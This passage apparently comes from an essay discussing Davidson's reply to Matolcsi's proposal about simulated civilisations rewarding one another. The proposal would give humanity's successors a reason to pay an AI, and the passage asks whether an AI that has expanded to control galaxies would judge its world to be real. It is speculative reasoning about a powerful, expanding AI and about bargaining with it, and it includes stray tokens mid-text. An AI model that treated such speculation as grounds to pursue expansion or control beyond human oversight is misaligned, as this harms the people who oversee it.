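Davidson answered that the number of simulators grows with the number of civilisations. If each civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated by a million others on average. Civilisations could reward only those they see rewarding others, although Davidson wasn't sure they would settle on this arrangement. The arrangement would give humanity's successors the causal reason to pay that Matolcsi's proposal lacks, because they might be in a simulation themselves. But the simulators would have to keep simulating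 the successors until the moment of payment, when they already control galaxies. Matolcsi expects an AI that has expanded that far to conclude that its world is real, and the successors could conclude the same about theirs.
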